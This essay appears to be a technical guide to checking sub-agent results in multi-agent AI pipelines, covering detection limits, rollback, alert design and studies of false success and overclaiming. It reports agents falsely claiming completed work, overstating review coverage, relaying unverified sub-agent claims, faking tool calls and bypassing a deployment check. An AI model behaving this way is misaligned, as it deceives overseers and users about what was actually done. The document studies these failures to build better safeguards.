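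Telling the sub-agent which measurement failed can help a wrong result pass the check. If the sub-agent learns that it made too few tool calls, it can open the same page three more times and return the same wrong total, and the run will look normal. If this kind of feedback raised the pass rate of wrong results from 40% to 70%, with everything else unchanged, errors would make up 7.6% of the accepted retries. Stroebl and colleagues warn that models trained against an imperfect check may learn to exploit its weaknesses, though they did not test this kind of feedback. Anthropic describes a related incident in which a deployment command failed a preliminary check and the agent retried with an option that skipped the check.

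Telling an agent which measurement caused a flag is most dangerous when the measurement only accompanies good work, as the number of calls does. Naming a broken rule is safer when following the rule is the goal. Claude Code usually tells the agent which rule an action broke, since an agent that stops trying to send private data outside the company has done what the rule requires. After a baseline flag, the retry instruction should be about the task, for example "read all five pages and take the total including tax". The orchestrator should also limit retries. Claude Code, for instance, goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session.

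### Undoing changes

Holding or discarding a result doesn't reverse anything the sub-agent did while producing it. If the invoice sub-agent also replaced the supplier's bank account number in the database, the new number stays there, and another sub-agent may use it for a payment.

The simplest protection is to delay the changes. The sub-agent can write to a temporary copy or return a list of proposed changes, which a program applies only after the result passes. *Cordon* (2026) describes such a system for agents that use tools. The system records the agents' effects provisionally and can cancel them together. Cancelling took a median of 4.17 milliseconds in 15 trials on prepared failures. At that speed, undoing file changes because of a mistaken flag wastes almost no time.

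Payments and sent emails are harder to reverse, because the company doesn't control the systems that receive them. *Always-On Agents* (2026) notes that such effects often can't literally be undone, and found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of the 435 works it surveyed. The usual substitute is a compensating action, such as requesting a refund. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) traces this to sagas, a database technique that divides a long job into small transactions and pairs each with an operation that reverses it. Engineers should write these operations in advance. *RAC* criticises one earlier system for having a language model work out the operation and its inputs, since the model may get them wrong.

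Compensation can fail too. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that it is a separate operation with its own permissions and possible faults. An error message from a tool doesn't prove that nothing happened, because the bank may have made the payment before the connection broke. A program should therefore check whether the payment exists before any retry, or it may pay the invoice again.

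*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) warns that when several agents work at once, reversing one agent's actions may require coordination with the others. For instance, restoring the old bank account number won't recover a payment that another agent has already sent to the new one. The log should link each outside action to the records that justified it, as *Always-On Agents* recommends, so that the company can list every payment that relied on the bad number.

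### Acting on one answer and escalating several

A flag is more useful to a reviewer if it comes with the answers that are still possible. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) propose a method for this, Conformal Social Choice, in *From Debate to Decision*. Three language models discuss a multiple-choice question over four rounds and give a probability for each option. A program averages the probabilities and keeps every option above a threshold, which it sets with the conformal rule so that the correct option is kept about 95% of the time. If one option remains, the system acts on it. If several remain, it sends them to a person, and if none remain, it requests a full review.

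The researchers tested the method on 4,158 questions from eight subjects. In the last round, the models unanimously chose a wrong answer 586 times and the correct one 3,434 times. The method kept more than one option, and so escalated the question, in 81.9% of the wrong cases and 31.9% of the correct ones. The unanimous answer would have been wrong in about 30% of these escalations, compared with 15% if a person had reviewed every unanimous answer.

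The results behind this average varied widely by subject. In mathematics, the method acted on almost every question and flagged only 4 of the 35 unanimous errors. In law, it kept any option with an average probability of at least 0.3%, which left about seven of the ten options, and it flagged 97.5% of the wrong unanimous answers and 95.9% of the correct ones. Flagged answers were wrong 32.4% of the time, compared with 32.0% for all unanimous answers, so the flag was almost useless to a reviewer trying to find errors. Even when the system could stop at the first round that left a single option, it escalated 93.8% of the law questions.

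A much simpler rule, acting only when the leading option has a probability of at least 95%, did nearly as well. It flagged 79.4% of the wrong unanimous answers and 26.8% of the correct ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that their method's advantages are its set of candidates and its guarantee. The guarantee covers only how often the correct option is in the set after a round chosen in advance. It doesn't cover stopping early or ensure that a single remaining option is correct. Wang and colleagues calibrated their threshold on complete discussions, so it does account for the models' usual influence on one another, unlike the threshold that failed in Hu and Su's experiments.

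An invoice has no fixed list of possible totals, so a program would first have to produce candidates, perhaps every amount printed on the invoice.

### What an alert has to contain

A message that an invoice scored 4.06 forces the reviewer to redo the sub-agent's work. A usable alert might contain the following.

| Content | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Failed the check (or: not checked) | Separates a suspicious result from an unexamined one |
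| Task and result | Total of invoice 4471: €12,400 | Shows what the sub-agent had to do |
| Unusual measurements, with the normal range | 2 tool calls, usually 5 to 7; supplier's usual total €900 to €1,600 | Suggests what to look for |
| Chance of error | 25% of similar flags were right | Supplies *p* for the cost rule |
| Candidates and source | €12,400 or €1,240, with page 1 of the invoice | Lets the reviewer decide by looking at one page |
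| Changes already made | Bank account number replaced at 14:02, with the old number | Shows what needs undoing |
| Waiting work and deadline | Payment due on Friday | Supplies *D* |

The orchestrator needs the result's status in a machine-readable field. A note above the text may be enough for a warning, but a language model can overlook it. Software should therefore enforce a hold by blocking the payment tool until someone releases the result.

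The alert should either leave out the sub-agent's own explanation or keep it separate from the evidence. Anthropic removes the agent's messages from the classifier's input because a persuasive justification could mislead the classifier into a bad decision. A hurried reviewer may be just as easy to mislead. If the reviewer sends the task back, the sub-agent should get the corrected instruction and the source page, but not the list of unusual measurements.

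## Wrong results that fall inside the baseline

None of these responses helps when the validator doesn't flag a wrong result. If all the result's measurements look normal, it goes to the orchestrator, and changing the threshold, the scoring formula or the calibration runs will not reliably stop it. An inequality bounds how much any validator can detect from a given set of measurements.

### The limit on detection

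Suppose a validator sees only certain measurements, such as tool calls, token counts and the invoice total. Let *P*₀ be the distribution of those measurements over correct results and *P*₁ their distribution over wrong ones. The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the two probabilities of any one set of values:

TV(*P*₁, *P*₀) = max over all sets *A* of |*P*₁(*A*) − *P*₀(*A*)| = ½ Σₓ |*P*₁(*x*) − *P*₀(*x*)|.

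The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no values in common. The limit is

detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ TV(*P*₁, *P*₀).

To prove it, let *F* be the set of values that the validator flags. The detection rate is *P*₁(*F*) and the false-alarm rate is *P*₀(*F*), so their difference is *P*₁(*F*) − *P*₀(*F*). The definition takes the maximum over all such differences, so this one cannot exceed that maximum.

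Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, state this limit for programs that monitor agents. The same inequality appears in research on detecting AI-written text. The version in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) also covers detectors that decide partly by chance, so flagging at random cannot beat the limit. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, show that a detector can reach the limit by flagging exactly the values that are more common in one group than in the other.

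In this invented example, the validator sees only the number of tool calls.

| Tool calls | Correct results | Wrong results | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or fewer | 5% | 25% | +20 |
| 5 to 7 | 85% | 55% | −30 |
| 8 or more | 10% | 20% | +10 |

The distance is half of 20 + 30 + 10, or 30 percentage points. This is the largest difference that any rule based on the number of calls can achieve between the share of wrong results it flags and the share of correct ones. A validator that flags every run outside the usual 5 to 7 calls reaches this limit, flagging 45% of wrong results and 15% of correct ones. If it flags only the short runs, the rates are 25% and 5%, a difference of 20 points.

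Chakraborty and colleagues also give the corresponding limit for AUROC:

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2.

At a distance of 0.3, the limit is 0.755. The best possible ranking in the example reaches only about 0.66, because it meets the first limit at one threshold and stays below it at the others.

The limit depends on what is measured, so adding a measurement can raise it but improving the formula can't. An experiment by Cao and colleagues shows how much a new measurement can matter. They had AI agents write programs that carry out a task without calling a language model at each step, along with checks meant to detect when something goes wrong. They then changed the environment so that many of the programs failed.

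In Seaquest, an arcade game in which a submarine rescues divers, the checks missed 52% of the failures. One check tested whether reaching a diver added one to the number on board. When the divers started swimming away, the submarine never reached any, so the check never ran and rescues fell to zero without an alarm. Changing the alarm threshold did not help, but when Cao and colleagues added 32 randomly chosen statistics from the same execution records, the checks missed only 4%.

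### One misread digit

Suppose the invoice sub-agent misreads €1,240 as €1,340. It still reads every page, looks up the supplier and makes the usual six tool calls. The record it returns has five valid fields and the usual length, and the total is within the supplier's normal range of €900 to €1,600. If the measurements have the same distribution for such errors as for correct results, the distance between the two distributions is 0 and the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate. A validator that flags 5% of correct results will then also flag 5% of these errors, which is no better than flagging results at random.

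Misreading one digit of 1,240 can give 36 different wrong totals. A baseline check would catch 13 of them because they fall outside the normal range. These are all nine errors in the first digit and four of the nine in the second. The other 23 totals fall inside the range and are off by up to €300.

When only some errors leave a trace, a tighter limit applies. Let *v* be the share of wrong results that look different from correct ones, and *f* the false-alarm rate. If the remaining errors look exactly like correct results, then

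detection rate ≤ *v* + (1 − *v*)*f*.

If all 36 misreadings are equally likely, *v* is 13/36. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, even a validator that caught every out-of-range total would detect only about 39% of the errors. In practice, a scanner misreads 3 as 8 more often than as 1, so a company would have to estimate *v* from its own errors.

In Singh and Pawar's experiment, the plausible dollar amounts were also harder to detect than the rest, as were the failed runs without a tool error in Naagarajan and Streif's data.

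Differences too small for judging one result can still show up in a large batch. Chakraborty and colleagues show that the distance between two distributions grows with the number of results examined together, unless the distributions are identical. Errors that leave no trace therefore can't be detected in a batch of any size. For other errors, the number of results needed can grow with 1/*δ*², where *δ* is the distance for a single result. Suppose the share of wrong invoices rises from 1% to 6%, and wrong and correct results differ by 0.3, as in the tool-call example. The overall distribution then shifts by 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015, and 1/0.015² is about 4,400. At 1,000 invoices a quarter, a company could need more than a year to notice the increase this way.

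### Normal results and correct results

A misread digit is a plausible, isolated error. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, found similar errors in real conversations between developers and coding agents. One agent created four files for pending tasks and reported that the number of tasks had risen from 6 to 14, when the correct number was 10. It had saved the files properly, and only the count was wrong. Another agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the work to the wrong place and reported "Done". A baseline of tool calls and test results could easily have missed both errors.

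Wrong quantities made up only 11 of the 339 false or unsupported claims that Yang and colleagues classified. This is weak evidence of how common they are, because the collection started from claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong, so it omits plausible numbers that nobody questioned. In a separate random sample of 435 work reports, 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim of some kind.

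A baseline can include a consistent error. Suppose the sub-agent has always returned one supplier's pre-tax subtotal instead of the total, and nobody noticed when building the baseline. The recorded totals average €1,000 with a standard deviation of €100. If an engineer corrects the instructions, the totals average €1,240, which is 2.4 standard deviations above the old mean, and the CUSUM chart would typically raise an alarm within about four runs. For this supplier, the validator does worse than guessing because it scores the wrong results as more normal than the correct ones.

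The opposite problem is a correct result that looks unusual, such as a supplier's bill for a whole year's service. Cao and colleagues measured how often a monitor raises false alarms when conditions change harmlessly. Their general monitor learned the usual ranges of many statistics from 20 normal runs of each program. In two arcade games and a task that adjusts the number of servers for an online service, it missed at most 18% of failures and raised false alarms on at most 3% of unchanged runs. But when the environment had changed and the program still worked, it raised an alarm in 52% to 69% of cases.

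A simpler rule, based on whether a program's success count fell below half its usual level, raised an alarm in at most 11% of those cases and missed fewer than 10% of failures. However, the rule works only if the program can detect whether it has succeeded. On AppWorld, the programs compiled daily reports and couldn't detect whether the reports were correct. There the general monitor missed 61% of failures, because the changes affected formats, identities and nested data that it did not record. Similarly, an invoice sub-agent has access to the total it extracted but can't detect whether that total is right.

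Someone who deliberately corrupts a result may also keep it within normal bounds, in which case the same limit applies.

### False success and how Advani labelled it

Some wrong results look normal to a reader but are statistically unusual. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined false success in two collections of agent runs. The first contained 9,876 customer-service runs from the public τ²-bench leaderboard. Agents built on eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, served airline, retail and telecom customers. A program judged each run by the final state of the environment, and 1,730 runs failed.

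Advani identified false successes by searching the agent's closing message for phrases that claimed completion ("has been processed", "all set") and phrases that admitted failure or passed the customer on ("I cannot", "transferring you to a human"). A failed run counted as a false success if its message contained only the first kind. This gave 616 false successes, 753 admitted failures and 361 ambiguous runs. Human labels agreed with the phrase search on 91.5% of 200 sampled runs, but the sample excluded ambiguous runs.

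False success made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview's. The Qwen model writes out its reasoning before it answers, but Advani found that it tended to use this reasoning to explain why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

The second collection came from AppWorld, where agents handle tasks such as email, payments and shopping. After finishing, an agent can write "success" or "fail" in a database field, so the label does not depend on the wording of a message. Advani kept only the two agent designs that sometimes wrote "fail", and only failed runs in which the agent had written either value. In 1,425 of these 1,879 runs (75.8%), the agent falsely reported success, and in the other 454 it admitted failure. The models, including GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, are old, but newer models also falsely claim completion. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming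 Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on sub-agents' claims to users without verifying them.

### Why the judges failed

Advani asked five language models, including GPT-4o and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, to judge whether the agent had completed its task. On τ²-bench, Advani tested each judge under five conditions: reading the full transcript, reading it without the closing message, checking a list of criteria first, seeing only the customer's requests and the tool data, and going through the run turn by turn. Claude Sonnet 4.5, reading the transcript without the closing message, had the best AUROC for separating false successes from correct runs, at 0.640. Three judges also received the benchmark's task specification, including the expected actions, and the best of these scored 0.632.

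The test used only about 200 false successes and correct runs, so the best judge's true value could plausibly be as high as 0.72. Even that would be weak for a judge that reads the full transcript, and worse than one of the simple detectors that Advani trained.

Advani attributes this to judges mistaking confident language for evidence. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges rated runs with a confident closing message 0.27 to 0.36 points less likely to have failed than runs in which the agent admitted failure. But an agent's admission is itself good evidence that it failed, so this gap supports the explanation less than it seems to. Removing the closing message, which is a better test, raised the AUROC of four of the five judges by less than 0.08 and lowered that of the fifth. Confident closing messages may therefore mislead judges somewhat, but they can't account for most of the judges'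 failure.

Advani's AppWorld result is not good evidence that judges fail. Three judges read the sequence of calls, either alone or with the task. Advani reports a best AUROC of 0.54 and suggests that the judges took long, complex sequences as a sign of success. But the test compared false successes with admitted failures and included no correct runs, so the right answer to "did the agent complete its task?" was no for every run. A perfect judge would have no reason to rank one group above the other, and could also score about 0.5.

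A newer judge with access to the work records did much better in another setting. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a coding agent's work report and the log of that work, and asked it to find unfaithful claims, meaning false or unsupported ones. Across 2,356 claims, it detected 60% of the unfaithful ones and flagged 4% of the faithful ones. A more detailed method, which directed the model to the kinds of false claim found in their earlier cases, raised detection to 87% and reduced false alarms to 2%.

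The same team wrote both the categories and the labels, which may favour a method built on those categories. The results don't contradict Advani's, because checking one claim against a log is a different task from deciding whether a whole job succeeded. But they suggest that a poor result from an older judge given a general question should not rule out judges altogether.

### Detectors trained on known failures

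Advani also trained three kinds of detector on labelled runs. Two used counts of words and two-word phrases, with more weight on the rarer ones. One of these was a logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of the counts, and the other used XGBoost. The third was DeBERTa, a small language model. On AppWorld, the detectors took sequences of calls as input instead of text. The table gives the AUROC for increasingly unfamiliar test runs.

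| Test runs | Logistic regression | XGBoost | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, random selection | 0.913 | 0.940 | 0.933 |
| τ²-bench, unseen model family | 0.904 | 0.913 | 0.895 |
| τ²-bench, unseen tasks | 0.849 | 0.825 | 0.827 |
| τ²-bench, unseen domain (airline or retail) | 0.696 | 0.665 | 0.660 |
| AppWorld, random selection | 0.879 | 0.972 | – |
| AppWorld, unseen model family | – | 0.856 | – |
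| AppWorld, unseen tasks | 0.915 | 0.953 | 0.923 |

These results qualify the limit for errors that merely look plausible. An AUROC of 0.83 on unseen tasks requires a total variation distance of at least about 0.42. On τ²-bench, the text of false successes therefore differed considerably from that of correct runs, even though the judges found little in the transcripts. The detectors had an advantage because they learned from runs with known outcomes which patterns accompany failure. In AppWorld, for example, agents in false successes tended to make many calls that read data, such as listing payment cards or past transactions, but none that changed anything before they reported success.

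The comparison on τ²-bench may still favour the detectors. By definition, every false success contains a phrase that claims completion, but Advani did not select correct runs by their wording. A detector can therefore improve its score just by finding the phrases used for labelling, and the two most important features were "has been" and "successfully". Advani tested for this by removing the closing message, and the AUROC was still 0.924.

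That test rules out the closing phrases as the whole explanation. But it seems to have used randomly selected runs, so the detector had probably seen other attempts at the same tasks and could have learned which tasks agents often fail. AppWorld avoids the overlap between labels and wording, but its detectors separated false successes from admitted failures. The strongest sign of an admitted failure was that the agent kept working after reporting. An orchestrator hardly needs help detecting failures that a sub-agent admits, so the 0.95 on AppWorld doesn't show how well a validator could separate false successes from correct results.

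### Transfer to other models and domains

The results for unseen model families look encouraging, but all the models on τ²-bench attempted the same tasks. A company that introduces a new model and new tasks together should therefore expect less than the 0.913 in the table.

A detector lost most of its accuracy when moved from airline to retail customers, or vice versa, because it relied on the vocabulary of one domain. Adding 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain raised logistic regression's score from 0.693 to 0.827. The same examples lowered XGBoost's score from 0.657 to 0.538, probably because XGBoost is more flexible and overfitted the small sample. A detector trained on 2024 models' runs on the earlier version of the benchmark scored 0.73 on the newer runs.

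One hundred known false successes are hard to collect. The whole airline collection contains only about 177, from nearly 1,800 runs. A baseline validator doesn't need them, but it has no way to learn which small differences matter.

### How many false successes a reviewer would find

Advani also compared XGBoost with the best judge when reviewers can check only a fixed share of runs. When each flags 10% of runs, XGBoost finds 72% of false successes and the judge finds 13%. However, the two were tested on different mixtures of runs. The precision and detection rates imply that about 7% of XGBoost's test runs were false successes, compared with about 45% of the judge's. Even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of its test runs would have caught only about 22% of the false successes among them.

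Converting both to the detector's mixture removes this problem. The false-alarm rates below follow from the published figures.

| | Detector | Best judge |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 72% | 13% |
| False-alarm rate | 5.4% | 7.6% |
| Published precision | 50% | 58% |
| Precision if 7% of runs are false successes | 50% | 11% |

The detector's advantage in finding false successes survives the correction. The judge's apparent advantage in precision disappears.

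The detector's figures probably overstate how well it would perform on new tasks. Together with the results for other flag rates, they imply an AUROC of about 0.91, which is much closer to the score on randomly selected runs than to the 0.825 on unseen tasks. Even in these results, half of the detector's flags were false alarms. Advani recommends using such a detector to choose which runs a person should review, and checking directly against the state of the environment when the stakes are high.

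### When a second party can see the outcome

False success was far less common in the telecom domain of τ²-bench than in the airline and retail domains. In airline and retail, only the agent can use tools, so the customer has to rely on what the agent reports. Barres and Dong (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, call this single control. In telecom, the agent and the simulated customer both have tools and can change the same environment, as when a support agent guides someone through a repair. This dual control lets the customer check whether the repair has worked.

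| Domain | Failed runs | False success | Admitted failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (single control) | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail (single control) | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom (dual control) | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

An agent that wrongly says the phone is working may hear at once that it isn't, and then has to try again or admit failure. Advani treats this as a hypothesis. There was only one dual-control domain, with 15 false successes, and it differs from the other domains in more than who controls the tools. For example, a telecom agent gives instructions for a repair, while an airline agent issues refunds and changes bookings.

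The phrase search might also work less well in telecom, since many of its patterns concern refunds, orders and reservations. This could explain only part of the difference, because even if every ambiguous telecom run were a false success, the share would be about 21%, less than half the share in the other two domains. A fairer test would run the same tasks twice, once with a customer who can check the outcome and once with one who can't.

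## Checks that use evidence from outside the result

A person with the invoice can see at once that its total is €1,240 and not €1,340, even if every measurement of the run looks normal. The invoice adds information that the result and the baseline don't contain. Suppose a share *m* of correct results match their source and a share *w* of wrong ones do. A validator that flags every mismatch has a detection rate of 1 − *w* and a false-alarm rate of 1 − *m*, so

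TV(*P*₁, *P*₀) ≥ *m* − *w*.

If 98% of correct totals and 3% of wrong ones match the invoice, checking the invoice makes the distance between correct and wrong results at least 0.95. Without that check, the distance was 0 for an error that doesn't affect the usual measurements.

The extra information can come from the sub-agent's tool-call log, the system the sub-agent changed, the original source or another agent, and each reveals different errors.

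| Error | Tool record | Changed system | Recomputing from the invoice | Second agent with the same extracted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-agent writes €1,340 where the text has €1,240 | Caught | Missed | Caught | Usually caught |
| Text-recognition program reads €1,340 | Missed | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Sub-agent returns the subtotal | Missed | Missed | Caught | Missed if the second agent does the same |
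| Sub-agent reports saving a record it never saved | Caught | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Sub-agent saves the record in a test database | Missed if the check looks only for a successful call | Caught | Missed | Missed |

### Claims against the tool record

If a sub-agent reports that it read all five pages of an invoice, a program can check the claim against the log. The program picks lines that appear on only one page and searches for them in the tool output that reached the model. If a page has no match, the sub-agent never read it. The check takes very little compute and requires a complete log but no past runs.

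*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* describes OverclaimBench, a test suite that applies this method to whole files. One line unique to a file is enough for the file to count as touched, which favours the agent. The researchers gave twelve models five review jobs: a security audit, an infrastructure review, a release check, a set of mathematical proofs and a software team's backlog. Each job had between 100 and 519 documents, which fitted into every model's context window. The researchers planted one to four defects in each set of documents, and the prompt asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review. They ran each job 20 times per model, but Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the jobs, which left 1,140 runs.

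| Outcome | Runs | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Incomplete, and the agent admitted it | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Incomplete, and the agent didn't mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Incomplete, and the agent claimed a full review | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |

In total, 67.9% of the runs were incomplete. The agent misled the reader in 80.4% of these, either by claiming a full review or by not mentioning the gap. This share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

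Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. The ratio doesn't isolate the effect of the false claim, because the mix of jobs differed between the groups. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, partly because many of them were reviewing the proofs, where the defects were harder to find. The effect of not reading is clearer, since agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had read in full and 1.8% of the others.

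A program measured the coverage, but Claude Opus 4.8 decided what each final report claimed. The researchers designed the jobs to be demanding because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates may not apply to simpler work such as processing five-page invoices.

Checking that an agent touched every file is a weak test, because 17.8% of the runs that did so read less than half of the lines. An agent may also miss an error in a line it has read. When a model received a single proof with a defective step, some runs restated the step in its usual, correct form and then certified the proof, although the log would show that they had read the file.

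### When the orchestrator reports for its sub-agents

To test whether delegation helps, the same researchers had six Claude and GPT models repeat the five jobs, 20 times each with sub-agents prohibited and 20 times with sub-agents required. The last row of the table is calculated from the published counts.

| | Sub-agents prohibited | Sub-agents required |
|---|---|---|
| Files touched, on average | 86.9% | 97.3% |
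| Lines read, on average | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading share of all reviews | 46.0% | 30.5% |

Delegation made the work more thorough and reduced the number of misleading reviews from 276 to 183. But the number of reviews in which the model admitted that its work was incomplete fell from 66 to 12, so someone who received an incomplete review from an orchestrator would rarely be told that it was incomplete. This doesn't prove that delegation made the models less honest, because the reviews that remained incomplete may have differed from the rest. Another possible reason for the drop is that an orchestrator may have to rely on its sub-agents' reports to know what they read.

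Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions internal reports and preliminary measurements suggesting that "the model can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". The statement comes from another model, Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic asked to compare a draft of the card with the company's internal records. Anthropic calls the review "broadly reasonable" and plans to analyse multi-agent settings, but it doesn't say how often the problem occurs. Until such figures exist, a company has good reason to run the log check before the orchestrator receives the report, rather than rely on the orchestrator to ask for evidence.

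### Tracing a value to its origin

A program can also check where a number came from. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) trace each value in an agent's answer to the output of a command, an input file or the prompt, or text the agent typed itself. A value that appears in none of these has no known origin.

This check works well for the misread digit. If the extracted text of the invoice contains 1,240 and the sub-agent returns €1,340, the number 1,340 normally won't appear in the tool output, so the validator can flag it. If the text-recognition program made the mistake, 1,340 appears in the output and the result passes. A subtotal also passes, because it is printed on the invoice.

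Sediqin and colleagues tested their method by inserting the correct answer into runs it had cleared. It flagged 36 of 38 runs when nothing in the run had produced the value, but only 2 of 45 when code that the agent executed had written it. An agent can therefore give an invented number an apparent origin by putting it in a script and printing it. Their method also uses the correct answers to decide which values to trace. An invoice validator doesn't need the correct answers for this, because the field that holds the total is already known.

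The log must come from the software that hosts the sub-agent, not from the sub-agent itself. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* cites METR's investigation of the incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts.

### Real checks that don't support the claim

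A log can contain a genuine, successful test that doesn't check what the sub-agent claims. Yang and colleagues found that 69% of the false or unsupported claims they classified overstated what the work had achieved, often alongside real edits and passing tests.

One agent uploaded a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had run on the previous version, and the new one had not started. Another agent reported that all tasks were complete after two tests of database indexes passed. Its code skipped tables whose keys already had the new form, so some of those tables could still lack their indexes. A third agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program. The stand-in took 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that the plugin would start without hanging, but it hung on the user's next attempt.

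A program that searches the log for a passed test would accept all three reports. The validator has to compare what the test covered with what the sub-agent claims, which usually takes a language model. With the detailed method that Yang and colleagues built on GPT-6 Astra, 91% of flags were correct, compared with 79% for the same model with a simple request. About one claim in five in their sample was unfaithful. If only 5% of claims were unfaithful, and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, about 67% of the detailed method's flags would be correct.

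The method raised some false alarms because it required too much evidence. In one case, an agent installed software packages and reported that the installation had created a certain file. The method flagged the claim because no later command confirmed that the file existed, although the installation normally creates it. Requiring separate confirmation of every claim would produce many such false alarms.

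Letting a false claim through also creates more work. In the cases that Yang and colleagues traced, dealing with one took an average of 4.3 further user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time, though the median time was only 5.6 minutes.

### Inspecting the changed system

Checking which version the server was running would have revealed the deployment error. For the invoice sub-agent, the validator can read the saved record from the accounting system and compare it with the returned one. It can also check that nothing else changed, such as the supplier's bank account number. The validator needs its own read-only access so that it doesn't depend on what the sub-agent reports about the system, and someone has to write the query for each task class. False success was rare in τ²-bench's telecom domain, where the customer could test the repair, which is consistent with such access being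 useful.

Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, compared this kind of check with two that see only the agent's work. An agent repeatedly edited a website to increase the number of people who signed up. A program simulated the visitors and counted sign-ups on a separate network that the agent couldn't reach. After each edit, one of three gates decided whether to keep it:

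- The self-report gate accepted any edit that the agent called an improvement.
- The judge gate used a stronger model, which saw the full files, the changes and its own earlier decisions, but not the sign-ups.
- The measurement gate accepted an edit only if sign-ups rose.

Each gate ran three times, with six edits per run, for 54 edits in all. The agent called every edit an improvement, but 56% of them either produced no gain or reduced sign-ups.

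| Gate | Harmful edits accepted | Good edits rejected | Highest sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 100% | 0% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Judge | 40% | 37% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Measurement | 0% | 0% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The site began with an average of 33.3 sign-ups, so all three arrangements improved it. In one run with the self-report gate, three useful edits raised sign-ups from 33 to 104. The next three edits, which added customer praise and another form field, seemed sensible, but sign-ups fell to 91.

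The measurement gate has perfect scores because its rule is to accept an edit exactly when the measure rises. The judge's error rates on the 18 edits correspond to accepting 4 of 10 harmful edits and rejecting 3 of 8 good ones. The judge could calculate the size of a page but had no way to determine how strongly the simulated visitors would react to it. On a second task, the agent had to meet five requirements that anyone could check in the files, such as an email field and a text of 40 to 80 words. The judge accepted no edits that failed to help on this task, while half of the edits the self-report gate accepted failed to help.

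Final sign-ups reached 110.0 when the agent was told only whether the measurement gate had accepted an edit, almost as many as the 113.0 when it also saw the sign-up numbers. The benefit therefore seems to come mainly from rejecting bad edits rather than from giving the agent better information.

Park and Choi describe the experiment as a pilot. It used one agent model, and three runs per gate are too few for the exact numbers to be reliable. After drafting the plan, they also broadened their measure of failure from edits with exactly no effect to edits with no gain.

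A measurement can also fail to match what the company wants. In one run, the agent removed the step that verified a visitor's email address. Sign-ups rose, so the edit measured as an improvement, but the judge rejected it because it would only add unverified accounts. An invoice check that counted saved records could likewise reward a sub-agent for saving duplicates.

### Checking a recorded success again

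A success recorded by a grading program may still be unreliable. Sediqin and colleagues checked 84 recorded successes by five agents on tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks. They reran the benchmark's grading program on the saved output, traced the values, compared the agent's completion claim with the new grade, and ran each task five more times. Only 19 of the 84 successes (22.6%) passed all four checks. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work in a computer's command line, 76 of 180 (42.2%) did.

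Failing a check doesn't make a result wrong. A passing result also failed the check if the grading program couldn't run offline or if the five new runs didn't all end in the same grade category. The repeated runs measure how far to trust the sub-agent's next result, so a company that needs to know whether one invoice total is correct can accept it from an unreliable sub-agent if it matches the invoice.

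Most of the rejections needed no language model. Rerunning the grading program and repeating the tasks accounted for 50 of the 65 rejected passes on Agents' Last Exam and 90 of the 104 on Terminal-Bench.

Repeated runs are expensive, and the answer they give is uncertain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once in five runs, but only 12 every time. Its results changed category on 25% of those tasks, and on 46% in a separate round on 50 of the same tasks. Repetition also can't reveal an error the sub-agent makes every time, such as always returning the subtotal.

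### Recomputing a random sample

Recomputing a total from the original invoice catches errors in the sub-agent's work and in the extracted text, but doing so for every invoice would remove most of the benefit of using the sub-agent. The company can instead check a random share *s* of the results. Each error then has a probability *s* of being sampled, however normal the result looks. If the reviewer notices a share *v* of the errors in the sample, the chance of catching each error is *s* × *v*. A program should draw the sample after the sub-agent returns its results, so that nothing in the run can depend on which results will be checked.

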